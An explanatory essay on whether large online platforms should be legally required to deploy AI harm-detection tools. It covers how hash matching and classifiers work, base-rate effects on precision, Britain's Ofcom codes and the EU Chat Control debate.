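# Should large platforms be legally required to deploy AI harm-detection tools?

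## What detection tools do and how often they err

Large online platforms (social networks, video sites, messaging services) run software that searches what people post and send for illegal or harmful material, such as images of child sexual abuse, fraudulent adverts, terrorist videos, intimate pictures shared without consent, and deceptive synthetic media. Companies do most of this searching by choice. Several governments now want to impose a detection duty, a legal obligation to search for a kind of content, as opposed to removing it once someone has reported it. Opponents want the law to rule out such a duty. Others want regulators to judge platforms by results, such as how much illegal material stays in circulation, and let companies choose their tools.

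Whether the law should require AI harm-detection tools depends partly on how well they work. "AI detection" covers several techniques that work and fail in different ways. When the harmful content a tool looks for is rare, even a tool with a low error rate can flag more harmless posts than harmful ones.

### Matching files against a list

A hash is a short string of digits that software computes from a file to identify it. In hash matching, a platform compares the hash of each upload with a database of hashes of files that someone has already judged illegal. The platform does not need to hold the illegal files.

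A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it catches only exact copies. A perceptual hash changes only a little when the picture changes a little, so it can also catch altered copies. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a paper from the British communications regulator Ofcom, gives a simplified example. The software turns a photograph grey, shrinks it and divides it into a grid of five squares by five. It averages the brightness within each square, then writes a 1 if the square is brighter than the average of all the squares and a 0 if it is darker. The resulting 25 digits are the hash. The software compares two pictures by measuring the distance between their hashes, which in simple versions is the number of digits that differ, and declares a match if the distance is within a set threshold. A higher threshold catches more cropped or recompressed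 copies, but also more unrelated pictures that happen to have similar hashes.

PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed in 2009, refines the same idea. It is the most widely used tool for detecting child sexual abuse material (CSAM), according to the European Commission's 2025 review of voluntary scanning, *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council*. *An Update on Voluntary Detection of CSAM*, by the Tech Coalition, an industry body, attributes the vast majority of companies' CSAM reports to hash matching.

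Hash matching misses new material, because a file that nobody has catalogued has no fingerprint in the database. The hash also describes the whole picture rather than the things in it. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two near-identical photographs of different hamburgers may. People who know how a hash function works can also alter an illegal image until it avoids detection, or create a harmless one that triggers a match.

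Outsiders often cannot check a hash list, because possessing the original files would be a crime, so a wrong entry may go unnoticed. In 2022, Ofcom reported that shared databases existed for child abuse images, terrorist content and intimate images, but not for fraudulent adverts. Hash matching was therefore not available for every harm a law might cover.

### Scoring content nobody has seen before

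To detect new material, platforms use classifiers. Developers train a model on many examples that people have labelled, say as fraud or not fraud, and adjust it until its scores separate the two groups. The model then scores how likely each new item is to belong to the category, and the platform chooses the threshold above which it blocks the item or sends it to a human reviewer. Tools that detect grooming (an adult's attempt to win a child's trust for sexual purposes) work on text in the same way. According to the European Commission, they rate a conversation on a series of characteristics, combine the ratings into one probability and flag conversations that exceed the threshold.

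A classifier measures how closely content resembles its training examples, but whether content is illegal often depends on facts outside it, such as whether the person in a picture consented, how old they are, or whether an advertised investment exists. *Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators* (2025) identifies sexual or intimate conversations as the most likely place for a grooming detector to make mistakes, with sex workers among the people it could wrongly accuse. It also notes that training transcripts often come from the evidence against convicted offenders, so if some groups are overrepresented in prison, a model may learn to associate their way of speaking with predation. The models that raised alarms earlier were also wrong more often when they did.

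### Checking where a file or an account comes from

Provenance data record how a file was made, including whether AI made it. They are stored either in metadata attached to the file or in an invisible watermark spread through its pixels. Software checks the metadata directly. For a watermark, it extracts a string of bits and counts how many match the expected pattern. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) reports tests with detection thresholds ranging from 0 to 96 matching bits. Accidental matches were too rare to measure in an experiment of practical size, so the researchers estimated their frequency with a formula. Missed matches were a bigger problem. After the researchers distorted the images, one watermarking method did little better than chance.

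Metadata are even more fragile, because a screenshot does not preserve them. Engineers therefore use watermarks and fingerprints to link a copy back to its record, a technique they call soft binding. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) benchmarks this technique for images, audio and video. Even if the linking worked perfectly, many files carry no mark, so the absence of one proves nothing. A mark also shows how someone made a file, not whether the file is harmful. For example, an AI-generated picture may be satire, while a scam may use a genuine photograph.

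Platforms also use information about an account, such as its age, its IP address, how many strangers it contacts and how often people report it. Software combines these signals into a risk score, much as a classifier does. The method doesn't need access to what people write, so it still works under end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. But without that access, it can mistake a busy newcomer for a swindler, or miss a criminal who has taken over an account with a clean history.

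Opinions differ on how useful such signals are for finding child abuse images. Ofcom cites research that identifies metadata, such as file and folder names, as one of the most effective ways to find them. The European Commission, citing a survey of companies, reports that providers do not consider metadata effective. The setting may explain part of the difference, since some of the research Ofcom relies on examined websites that host such images, while the Commission was concerned with messaging and webmail.

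### Counting the errors

All these methods end in a yes or a no, and either answer can be wrong. A false positive is harmless content that a tool flags as harmful. A false negative is harmful content that it misses. Four rates follow:

- Recall is the share of all harmful items that the tool flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of all harmless items that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful.
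- The base rate is the share of all content that is harmful before anyone applies a tool.

People often confuse recall, the share of target items a tool finds, with precision, the share of its flags that are correct, but the two can differ widely. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) tested ways of finding pictures of children in the data used to train image generators. One method found 93.9% of them but also flagged 35.0% of the pictures without a child, so only 35.2% of its flags were correct.

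Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. A stricter setting reduces false alarms and lets more harmful items through. What a given setting means for precision depends on the base rate, through a formula that follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{recall} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{recall} \times \text{base rate} + \text{false-positive rate} \times (1 - \text{base rate})}$$

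The top line is the share of all content that the tool flags correctly. The bottom line adds the share that it flags wrongly.

Microsoft's scanning gives a realistic base rate for child sexual abuse material. In 2024, according to the European Commission, the company processed 9.6 billion items worldwide and identified just over 26,000 as such material, or 2.7 per million. Suppose a platform with that base rate runs a classifier with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. Of every billion items, 2,700 are abusive, and the classifier flags 2,430 of them and misses 270. It also wrongly flags about a million harmless items. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore 2,430 out of roughly 1,002,430, or 0.24%. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 2.4 per million, some 400 times lower.

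Microsoft's ratio includes only what its tools found, so the true base rate is higher by an unknown amount. Base rates also differ widely between services and harms. LinkedIn found one abusive item among more than 24 million from the EU in 2024, while a channel that criminals favour may carry a lot of fraud. The table shows the same classifier at different base rates.

| Harmful items per million | True hits per billion items | False alarms per billion items | Precision |
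|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 2,430 | 1,000,000 | 0.24% |
| 27 | 24,300 | 1,000,000 | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 900,000 | 999,000 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 9,000,000 | 990,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 90,000,000 | 900,000 | 99% |

If Microsoft's tools had found only a tenth of what was there, the second row would apply, and about 98 flags in 100 would still be wrong.

The bottom row shows a mistake in the European Commission's report. Thorn, an American non-profit that builds detection software, states that its classifier can run at 99% precision, and the Commission takes this to mean a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With 90% recall, both figures can be true only if about one in ten scanned items is abusive, which is tens of thousands of times Microsoft's rate. A vendor's precision figure therefore means little unless one knows what share of the scanned content is abusive. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False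 Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) finds that European courts and legislators struggle with this base-rate fallacy more generally.

The same calculation is easier to do mentally with odds. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) divides recall by the false-positive rate, then multiplies the result by the odds that an item was harmful to begin with. The classifier above has a ratio of 900, so a flag multiplies the odds that an item is harmful by 900. Starting from odds of 2.7 in a million, that still leaves more than 400 wrong flags for each right one.

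This is also why companies run several checks in a row. All the firms that reported to the Commission combine different technologies and add human review. If a second classifier of the same quality made its mistakes independently of the first, precision among items that both flagged would rise from 0.24% to about 69%, and recall would drop to 81%. But independence is an optimistic assumption, because models trained on similar examples tend to misjudge the same pictures.

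Whether a given precision is good enough depends on what happens after the tool flags something. A table in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a defence that stops 900 of 1,000 attacks but also interrupts 990 legitimate interactions when 1% of all interactions are attacks, a precision of 47.6%. That may be tolerable if the system triggers a phone call before a large bank transfer, but may not be if it cuts off ordinary calls. Checking only at high-value moments such as large transfers also raises the share of attacks among the interactions checked, which improves precision without changing the detector.

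### From permission to obligation

The mildest way for a law to push platforms towards these tools is to permit their use. EU rules on the confidentiality of electronic communications restrict what providers may do with private messages, but since 2021 a temporary exemption has let webmail and messaging services scan voluntarily for child abuse. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reported the latest extension in July. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), from the news site anoni.net, gives the new regulation's expiry date as 3 April 2028.

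The exemption requires firms that scan to publish a yearly report on the data they processed and the errors their tools made, which is why Microsoft's figures are public.

Removal on notice goes further by requiring platforms to act, but only after someone reports the content. Britain now gives platforms 48 hours to take down intimate images shared without consent, according to Ofcom's *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* (2026). A company can meet that rule with a complaints form and enough staff, but the rule does not stop someone from uploading the same picture again the next day.

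A duty to manage risk applies before anyone complains. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires providers to assess the risks on their services and put proportionate systems in place, as the online safety minister summarised it to Parliament (Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*). Ofcom then publishes codes of recommended measures. These work like a "safe harbour", in the words of Ofcom's *Our approach to developing Codes measures*, because a provider that adopts all the applicable measures counts as complying with the law. A provider may decline them, but it must then show that its alternative meets the same duties, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK intimate image abuse rules sharpen expectations for platforms, search engines*.

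Britain has moved to matching known content through these codes. The first code, in December 2024, recommended matching files and web addresses against lists of known child abuse material, according to the lawyer and blogger Graham Smith (*Ofcom's proactive technology measures*, 2025). Ofcom added intimate images in May 2026 and warned companies in September that they had only weeks left to comply (Ofcom, 2026). On 16 November it decided to add terrorist content (Ofcom, *Statement*, 2026).

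A separate draft code in the same November package goes furthest, recommending that certain services use technology that can detect previously unidentified child abuse images. Parliament has 40 days to object, and the measures would take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues them. Ofcom had proposed similar tools for fraud and illegal suicide content in 2025, and it will consult next spring on a broader range of harms.

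The precision problem is worst at this step, yet Ofcom has tended to avoid giving numbers. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* recommends that perceptual hash matching strike "an appropriate balance between precision and recall". Smith made a similar observation about the 2025 proposals for new content, which described an evaluation process but set no concrete parameters.

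Ofcom also has the power to issue a Technology Notice requiring a particular provider to deal with terrorist or child abuse content, where it considers this necessary and proportionate (Ofcom, 2026). It cannot use this power until the minister approves minimum standards of accuracy and tools that meet them are accredited. In its advice on those standards, Ofcom backed accreditation by audit and rejected mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026).

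A law that requires scanning can cover far fewer people than one that allows it. In June 2026 the EU's Council and Parliament were arguing over whether services may voluntarily scan all their users or must scan only those under suspicion (Meister 2026, *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*). EU law also forbids governments from imposing general monitoring, which means checking everything that all users post or send.

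### Public posts, private messages and the size of the platform

A platform already stores, ranks and displays public posts, so scanning them adds little intrusion. Private messages differ in law and often in engineering. The Online Safety Act bars Ofcom from recommending proactive scanning of private communications in its codes, though a Technology Notice against child abuse can cover private messages. With end-to-end encryption, the platform cannot read messages on its servers, so detection software would have to run on the user's phone. Ofcom warned in 2022 that attackers could then extract parts of the hash function or the database from the app. EU negotiators have provisionally left encrypted content out of their permanent rules. By late November they had not settled whether voluntary scanning may cover new images and grooming, or whether a judge must approve it. They meet again on 8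 December.

Most proposals for a detection duty would cover large platforms, but legal systems define "large" differently. The EU's Digital Services Act places its heaviest obligations on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Britain sorts services into Categories 1, 2A and 2B, with the largest user-to-user services in Category 1. According to Ofcom, the minister sets the thresholds based on number of users, functions and other relevant factors.

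The British detection measures depend on a combination of size, risk and function rather than on those categories. The intimate-image measure, for instance, concerns services on which people can post photographs, videos or other visual images (Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026)). Open Rights Group (2025), a digital-rights campaign group, warned that the 2025 proposals would affect file-storage and file-sharing services as well as social networks, and that all of them would have to complete a risk assessment.

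## The case for a legal duty to detect

Supporters of a detection duty accept that the tools make mistakes. In *Myth Busting & Facts on the Proposed Regulation on Child Sexual Abuse* (2025), ECLAG, a coalition of European child-protection groups, compares the tools to speed cameras, which societies keep despite false alarms because they reduce accidents. ECLAG was defending a European Commission proposal that would let a court or an independent authority order a service to search for child sexual abuse material and grooming. EU negotiators have since concentrated on voluntary scanning. Britain has gone further. Its government, its regulator Ofcom and groups that speak for victims defend detection on much the same grounds as ECLAG.

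### More content than people can review

When Ofcom proposed wider use of automated tools in June 2025, it pointed to the amount of content that appears online every day, according to Decision Marketing's *Ofcom: Online crackdown working*. Microsoft scanned 9.6 billion items in 2024. Checking them by hand at ten seconds each would occupy nearly 15,000 people for a year and require them to look at strangers' files.

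Reports from the public don't make up for a lack of automated detection. In 2021, by ECLAG's count, the 50 hotlines in the INHOPE network processed 928,278 web addresses reported by the public, while companies sent 85 million files to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because one address can hold many pictures and many companies can report the same picture. Still, the difference is so large that software must be finding a great deal that the public never reports.

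Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) attributes a further increase in intimate images shared without consent to generative AI, and Telecompaper's *Ofcom announces stronger online safety rules to protect children* reports that Ofcom introduced its latest rules because of AI-driven growth in CSAM. Hash matching alone becomes less effective as the number of newly generated images grows.

This is a good argument for using detection software but a weaker one for requiring it, because the companies that reported those 85 million files were mostly searching by choice. American law obliges companies to report the abuse images they find but not to look for them.

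### Sparing victims the search

A system that relies on reports needs somebody to notice the crime and speak up. ECLAG says children often don't, because they may not know that anyone recorded the abuse, may be too young to describe it, or may keep quiet out of shame or because the offender has threatened them. It cites a study in which 83% of 11- to 17-year-olds who had been sexually assaulted by another young person had told nobody. That study concerned assaults rather than images, so it doesn't measure how many images go unreported.

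Ian Murray, Britain's online safety minister, said when he announced new rules in November that platforms must hunt for child sexual abuse material and "not wait for it to be reported". The culture department's announcement, *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (DCMS, 2026), also quotes Hannah Swirsky of the Internet Watch Foundation, the charity that runs Britain's hotline for abuse images. Swirsky said that for victims, "knowing the sharing of their sexual abuse can finally be stopped" in more places is "a lifeline".

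Ofcom describes psychological, emotional and professional damage to adults whose intimate pictures circulate without their consent. It says the difficulty of getting the pictures taken down and the fear that they will resurface make the damage worse. Britain's 48-hour takedown rule still leaves victims to find and report each copy.

Hash matching moves most of the work of finding copies of abusive intimate pictures from the victim to the platform. Ofcom's benchmark is StopNCII.org, a database to which people submit hashes of their own intimate pictures. Their own device computes the hash, so the picture never leaves it. One submission can block copies on every service that uses the database. The victim must still know the picture exists and have a copy, so Ofcom also asks platforms to add the hashes of abusive pictures they come across themselves.

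Because nobody at the database has looked at the picture, someone could submit the hash of a harmless photograph they dislike. Under Ofcom's measure, the first time an upload matches a hash that nobody has verified, the platform should treat the match as grounds for suspicion and review the picture. The platform can remove later matches without review if it has enough confidence in the tool. If a reviewer finds that the picture is not an intimate image, the platform should take reasonable steps to get the hash deleted.

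A duty to detect fits the technology best when a victim has already identified a particular picture. The software looks for that picture, and the platform does not have to guess whether the subject consented.

### Uneven effort between companies

When scanning is voluntary, firms can stop or never start. Murray said in November that the online world "has been left to police itself for too long".

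ECLAG's main evidence comes from 2021, when a gap in EU law led Facebook to stop detection in the EU for ten months. The amount of CSAM found and removed fell by 58%, though this figure doesn't measure how much was circulating. Because Facebook stopped for legal reasons rather than out of indifference, the episode supports a law that permits scanning more directly than one that requires it.

The case for compulsion is stronger for small file-sharing sites. In March 2025 Ofcom opened an enforcement programme on such sites, which offenders often use to distribute abuse images. Two of those it investigated, 1Fichier and Gofile, then worked with the regulator to install perceptual hash matching, a technology by then more than 15 years old, according to Bristows' *Ofcom publishes update on 11 investigations under the Online Safety Act*. SCL's *Ofcom issues update on Online Safety Act investigations*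 reported that four others, Krakenfiles, Nippydrive, Nippyshare and Nippyspace, blocked visitors from Britain instead. This keeps most British users off those sites but does not remove the files.

Pressure from a regulator can also produce results before any code requires them. In June 2026 Snap, Meta and Roblox promised new protections against grooming, some using AI detection, after Ofcom had demanded action in March (SCL's *Tech firms commit to stronger anti-grooming measures in response to Ofcom demands* (2026)). These promises are weak evidence of what firms would do if nobody could penalise them, because Ofcom has enforcement powers.

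Uneven detection efforts matter because offenders can move between platforms. ECLAG says they already steer conversations with children towards end-to-end encrypted services to avoid detection. If that is right, offenders could respond to a duty on large platforms by moving to smaller ones, so the argument also supports covering small, risky services. Ofcom has partly accepted this in its rules for intimate images.

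### Standards that private scanning lacks

ECLAG's last argument is meant for people who worry about surveillance. By the coalition's count, more than 200 companies already scan. Under a voluntary system, each company decides which tool to use, what threshold to set and how much intrusion is acceptable. A public rule could move those decisions to legally accountable bodies.

The Commission's proposal would have worked in stages. A provider would first assess the risk that people use its service for child abuse, then take preventive steps, such as safer design or better reporting tools. A court or independent authority could order detection only if a significant risk remained. The order would cover the risky part of the service for a limited time. A new EU Centre would approve the technology, maintain the database and filter out unfounded reports before they reached the police. Data protection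 authorities could advise during the process.

ECLAG does not want detection orders to replace voluntary scanning. If they did, a provider could not lawfully scan for abuse until it had failed its risk assessment, and it can hardly assess the risk without scanning.

A legal duty to detect harm can bring oversight, which is a serious reply to the charge that it means unchecked surveillance. But EU law already requires firms that scan voluntarily to publish yearly figures on errors, so some oversight is possible without forcing firms to scan. Whether a duty adds much more depends on how demanding its standards are, and Britain offers one example.

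### How the British codes bind

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires services on which users share content to take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering "priority illegal content" and to minimise how long it stays up, according to Ofcom's *Legal framework, impact assessment and glossary*. The Act does not require platforms to install any particular tool. More than 130 offences count as priority offences, according to Ofcom (2026), in its annual report on its detection powers. The government reads these provisions as a duty to look for illegal content. Its *Final Statement of Strategic Priorities for Online Safety* states that the Act requires platforms to "proactively identify and remove illegal content", and names fraud, terrorism and the stirring up of hatred among the examples.

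Ofcom's codes of practice include the use of these tools. A provider must either follow the codes or show that its own measures meet the duty equally well, as the government confirms in *EM to Draft Amendments Illegal Content Codes*, a memorandum to Parliament. Ofcom can take enforcement action against a provider that does neither.

Britain formally regulates results and only recommends tools, but platforms have good reason to adopt the recommended ones. A platform that does so can be confident that it complies, while one that designs its own system has to persuade the regulator afterwards. It is also hard to think of another way to find one catalogued image among millions of uploads. DCMS's November announcement that new laws "force porn sites to use tech" overstates the legal position but probably describes what happens in practice.

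### From known images to unknown ones

Ofcom's first codes, which took effect in March 2025, went no further than matching for known CSAM. Smith recounts that Ofcom had also suggested software that searches for keywords associated with some kinds of fraud in its original consultation, but dropped the idea and said it would return to fraud later.

Ofcom returned to fraud in June 2025, when its *Pushing platforms to go further* (2025) announced a package that included hash matching for terrorist content and intimate images. Under the most ambitious proposal, which did not rely on a list of known files, certain relatively large platforms would research whether suitable technology existed to detect several harms, install it if it did, and bring any existing tools into line with Ofcom's criteria. Smith lists the harms as fraud and financial offences, CSAM images, links to CSAM, grooming, and the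 encouragement of suicide.

Ofcom then separated the intimate-image measure from the package and fast-tracked it because of what it called the urgent need to protect women and girls. Its decision, made in May 2026, covers two groups of services on which people can share pictures or video. The first group is services at high risk of intimate-image abuse that are mainly pornographic, have more than 700,000 monthly users in Britain, or store and share files. The second is services at medium or high risk that have more than 7 million monthly British users, which Ofcom's codes call "large". A small file-sharing site can therefore face the same expectation as a social network.

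Ofcom's text has several conditions meant to limit errors:

- The software should check only content that people communicate publicly.
- Human moderators should review an appropriate proportion of what it flags, depending on how reliable the tool has proved and how much a wrong decision would hurt the person who posted the picture.
- In setting the threshold, the platform should consider how common the abuse is on its service and what share of the flags are false.
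- It should keep a written record of how it balanced precision against recall, and review the balance at least every six months.

These conditions give a regulator something to inspect, which purely private scanning does not. But without a maximum error rate, two platforms could choose very different thresholds and both comply, as long as each could explain its choice.

On 16 November 2026 Ofcom decided on the remaining measures. Besides those on terrorist content and new CSAM images, Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2026) extends hash matching for known CSAM to more services and clarifies that pornographic sites with user uploads should use it. The draft code on new CSAM is separate from the four existing codes that the other changes amend. DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) labels the draft code "Proactive Technologies (unknown content)".

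| Content | Method | Ofcom's decision | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known CSAM | Hash matching and matching of web addresses | December 2024 | March 2025 |
| Intimate images shared without consent | Hash matching | May 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| Known CSAM, on more services | Hash matching | November 2026 | February 2027, unless Parliament objects |
| Terrorist content | Hash matching | November 2026 | February 2027, unless Parliament objects |
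| New CSAM images | Tools for unidentified material | November 2026 | February 2027, unless Parliament objects |
| Fraud, grooming, suicide content | Automated detection | Postponed | Consultation in spring 2027 |

These measures can take effect without a vote in Parliament, provided neither House objects during the 40 days of scrutiny. They are expected to start in February 2027 (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*).

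According to Martin, the duty to look for new CSAM applies to large platforms and covers only what users share publicly. For encrypted chats, a platform may judge a whole group by its profile picture, its description or coded terms that a British police report supports. Ofcom acknowledged that such enforcement could interfere significantly with users' privacy. Platforms do not have to apply the rules where doing so would "materially compromise the security" of a service, but high costs or the need to redesign a product do not excuse them on their own.

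The measure covers only public posts, so it misses much of the problem that child-protection groups describe. ECLAG reports that two-thirds of children who received sexually explicit material online received it through private messages. The Internet Watch Foundation welcomed the November package and said there was "more work to be done".

### Why Ofcom postponed fraud, grooming and suicide content

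Ofcom explained that, of the detection tools it had considered, it had "a high degree of confidence" only in those for CSAM images, as Martin reported.

The distinction makes sense given how the tools work. A sexual picture of a young child is illegal whatever the caption says, so software can detect a good deal from the image alone. Whether an investment advert is fraudulent depends on facts outside it, and a post about suicide may be a plea for help, a memorial or an encouragement to die. Smith objected to the 2025 proposals on these grounds, arguing that software with access only to a post and some platform data will always lack context. Smith applied this argument to all real-time automated moderation, including for CSAM, whereas Ofcom now treats CSAM images as the exception.

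The postponement also weakens the argument from volume. Human reviewers cannot keep up with fraudulent adverts and grooming messages any more than they can with abuse images. If volume alone justified a duty, Ofcom would have had no reason to treat them differently. Ofcom, the regulator most committed to detection, also requires good evidence that a tool works for the particular harm.

Users have protection against some of these harms while the measures are postponed. Under the codes, services should already prevent strangers from contacting children. From February, a service that doesn't apply those restrictions to everyone should use highly effective age checks to work out which accounts need them. This doesn't require software that reads conversations. For fraud, the general duty in the Act still applies, but the codes include no measure on running detection software, and Ofcom has now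 postponed such a measure twice.

In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (2026), Smith reports that supporters of the Act are frustrated by the pace and complain that Ofcom is too cautious, reads its powers too narrowly and enforces too little. Ofcom told a House of Lords committee that it has to consult, gather robust evidence, take account of human rights law and hear companies out before it decides. The Act became law in October 2023. In the House of Commons Library briefing *The Online Safety Act* (2026), Woodhouse expects full implementation by mid-2027. The November measures will have taken about 20 months from proposal to effect. If the next round takes as long, no code will recommend fraud detection until around the end of 2028.

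The complaint that a public rule is slow is awkward because much of the delay comes from the safeguards that supporters cite as the rule's advantage, such as independent scrutiny and evidence that the tools work.

### Technology Notices

Codes cover classes of service and allow alternatives, but a Technology Notice lets Ofcom order one company to act. Under section 121 of the Act, Ofcom can require a provider to use a specific accredited tool against terrorist or child abuse content. For child abuse content only, it can also require the provider to use its best endeavours to develop or find a tool that meets official standards of accuracy.

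Only notices about child abuse can cover private messages, while those about terrorism apply only to public content. Ofcom said in November that it has no power to regulate people's devices, and it left scanning on users' phones out of the codes. According to Martin, it did not rule out such scanning for the future but left the question to this part of the Act.

Before it can issue a notice, Ofcom has to commission a report from a skilled person on whether the notice is justified and what it should demand. It must then send the company a warning notice and consider the reply. In judging whether the notice is necessary and proportionate, Ofcom must consider the kind of service, how much of the content is on it and what the company already does about that content. If it wants to impose a particular tool, it must also weigh the effect on freedom of expression and the risk of breaching privacy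 law. These steps, which Ofcom set out in its annual report, resemble the ones ECLAG wanted from the EU, except that a regulator rather than a court makes the decision.

At the end of 2025 none of this was operational, because the accuracy standards didn't exist. Ofcom was still working through more than 800 responses to its consultation, 782 of them from an Open Rights Group campaign defending end-to-end encryption. The government published the standards on 4 September 2026 as *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (CSEA is child sexual exploitation and abuse). By mid-November Ofcom had not announced any accredited tool, so it could not yet order a company to use one.

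The standards apply only to this part of the Act, so a platform that installs software to detect new CSAM under the November code does not need an accredited product. From February, large platforms may therefore be running unaccredited classifiers on public posts, while there is still no tool that can be required under the stricter regime.

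## The case against any legal duty to detect

Opposition to detection duties is strongest when they cover private messages. The longest fight has been over the EU's proposed child sexual abuse regulation, which critics call Chat Control. Its opponents include the European civil-liberties network European Digital Rights (EDRi), the American civil-liberties group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), and Patrick Breyer, who sat in the European Parliament for the German Pirate Party until 2024.

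Scientists have also written five open letters since 2023. The latest objects to the detection measures in the EU proposal. It had 594 signatories on 1 December (The Brussels Times, *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal*, 2026) and more than 650 a day later (Alvy, *Más de 650 científicos y expertos en seguridad advierten de los peligros*, 2026).

Some of these opponents do not reject every duty. The scientists would allow scanning limited to suspects identified by a judicial authority, but they reject searching everyone on a service. Breyer objects to such searches even when companies conduct them by choice. Their case therefore leaves room for some legal compulsion, but it also counts against much of the scanning that companies already do voluntarily.

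### Searching people nobody suspects

EDRi's main complaint in its position paper is that the EU proposal "treats every internet user as a potential child abuser" instead of pursuing genuine suspects. This objection applies even to a perfect scanner, which would still have to examine everybody's messages to find the criminal ones. The scientists compare scanning to "installing a camera in every living room to detect domestic disputes" and sending the footage to the police. People would refuse such a camera however well it recognised a dispute. The scientists also expect scanning to make people, particularly teenagers, less willing to communicate freely.

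The argument depends on the claim that software searches a person even when it finds nothing and no human looks. That is debatable for hash matching, which computes a fingerprint of a photograph and, if there is no match, reveals nothing about the photograph to anyone. In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation described matching of known images as effective, already in use and privacy-preserving, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*. The comparison with a living-room camera is fairer for a classifier that judges the content of a conversation and passes doubtful cases to a stranger. The scientists also worry about who controls the scanner, since an undemocratic government could set it to look for memes that mock the government.

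Supporters of the proposal reply by pointing to its safeguards. ECLAG's *Myth Busting Facts on EU CSA Regulation* (2023) describes a sequence of risk assessment, reviews, checks and a court order that would make misuse of the technology "virtually impossible". But the court would decide whether a service was risky, not whether any particular user was a suspect. The safeguards therefore address the fear of arbitrary power but not EDRi's objection, because innocent users of a risky service would still have their messages scanned.

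The objection is much weaker for public posts. The legal service of the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, considers suspicionless scanning of communications unlawful but, according to Meister, finds voluntary scanning of public content unproblematic. Britain's codes recommend detection only for publicly shared content, so the objection has little force against them. It has more force against a Technology Notice, which can cover private messages.

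### Errors among hundreds of millions of users

The scientists' second argument is the base-rate problem. They warn that an error rate of a few percentage points would expose millions of innocent people's pictures, videos, location data and other information to the authorities, and that this data might be stored for years.

The argument also holds at lower error rates, because false alarms far outnumber correct detections even at 0.1% when abuse is as rare as it is on Microsoft's services. But it assumes that abuse is rare, which may not be true of a file-sharing site that offenders favour.

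It also applies more strongly to some tools than others. The scientists are most critical of tools meant to find material nobody has catalogued. In their September 2025 letter, quoted in Breyer's *‘Danger to Democracy’*, they state that no machine-learning algorithm can find such material "without committing a large number of errors". The 2026 letter is milder about perceptual hashing, calling it "considerably less precise and secure than originally claimed" and warning that attackers could trigger false matches against innocent users.

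In November, Ofcom reached nearly the opposite conclusion about new images, expressing a high degree of confidence in tools for detecting them. They disagree partly because Ofcom was deciding about public posts on large platforms, while the scientists had in mind the private messages of hundreds of millions of people, where abuse may be rarer and a reviewer's mistake more intrusive. Even so, a legislator who accepts the scientists' statement as written would have to doubt Ofcom's measure as well.

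It is also unclear how long the argument will hold. Writing in Euronews (2023), scientists criticised the proposal for "deep technical flaws that cannot be solved", but under the next heading they said the technology was "not there yet". If the problem is immature technology, the objection will no longer apply once the tools improve, and AI has improved enormously since 2023. Even with better models, though, detection would need an extremely low false-positive rate because abuse is rare. Offenders can also adapt to the detector because, as the 2025 letter points out, every known algorithm can be evaded.

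Ylva Johansson, then the European commissioner for home affairs, published a response to the first letter in July 2023. Troncoso and Preneel (2023), two of the letter's organisers, complained that she had responded to statements they had never made. ECLAG replies with the comparison with speed cameras and points out that the planned EU Centre would filter reports.

The two sides disagree about when a false alarm becomes harmful. If the harm begins when the police act, good human review prevents most of it. The scientists think the harm begins when a stranger opens a private photograph of somebody who has done nothing wrong, which makes the review itself part of the harm. They object that flagged files may also go to bodies such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, where more people could see them.

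### Companies doing police work

Opponents argue that a detection duty gives companies the power to search messages without the rules that restrain police. A police officer who wants to read someone's letters normally needs grounds for suspicion and a judge's permission, but a platform needs neither to scan messages.

The German bar association wants conditions placed on detection in private communications. Its president, Stefan von Raumer, told reporters that such detection must be based on concrete suspicion, ordered by a judge, and limited to named suspects and known abuse material (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). He also wants protection for what clients tell their lawyers, which a scanner cannot easily recognise as privileged.

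This argument works only if a company's search counts as the state's search. That is easier to accept when a court or agency has ordered the search than when a company scans by choice, but Breyer and von Raumer apply the argument to both. In TechRadar's *A disaster waiting to happen*, Breyer argues that scanning violates the secrecy of correspondence just as severely when it is called voluntary. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes the journalist Ken Macon on how a formally voluntary scheme can still compel companies to scan. He reads the Council's text of November 2025 as rewarding or penalising services according to whether they scan. Britain's codes put platforms under similar pressure.

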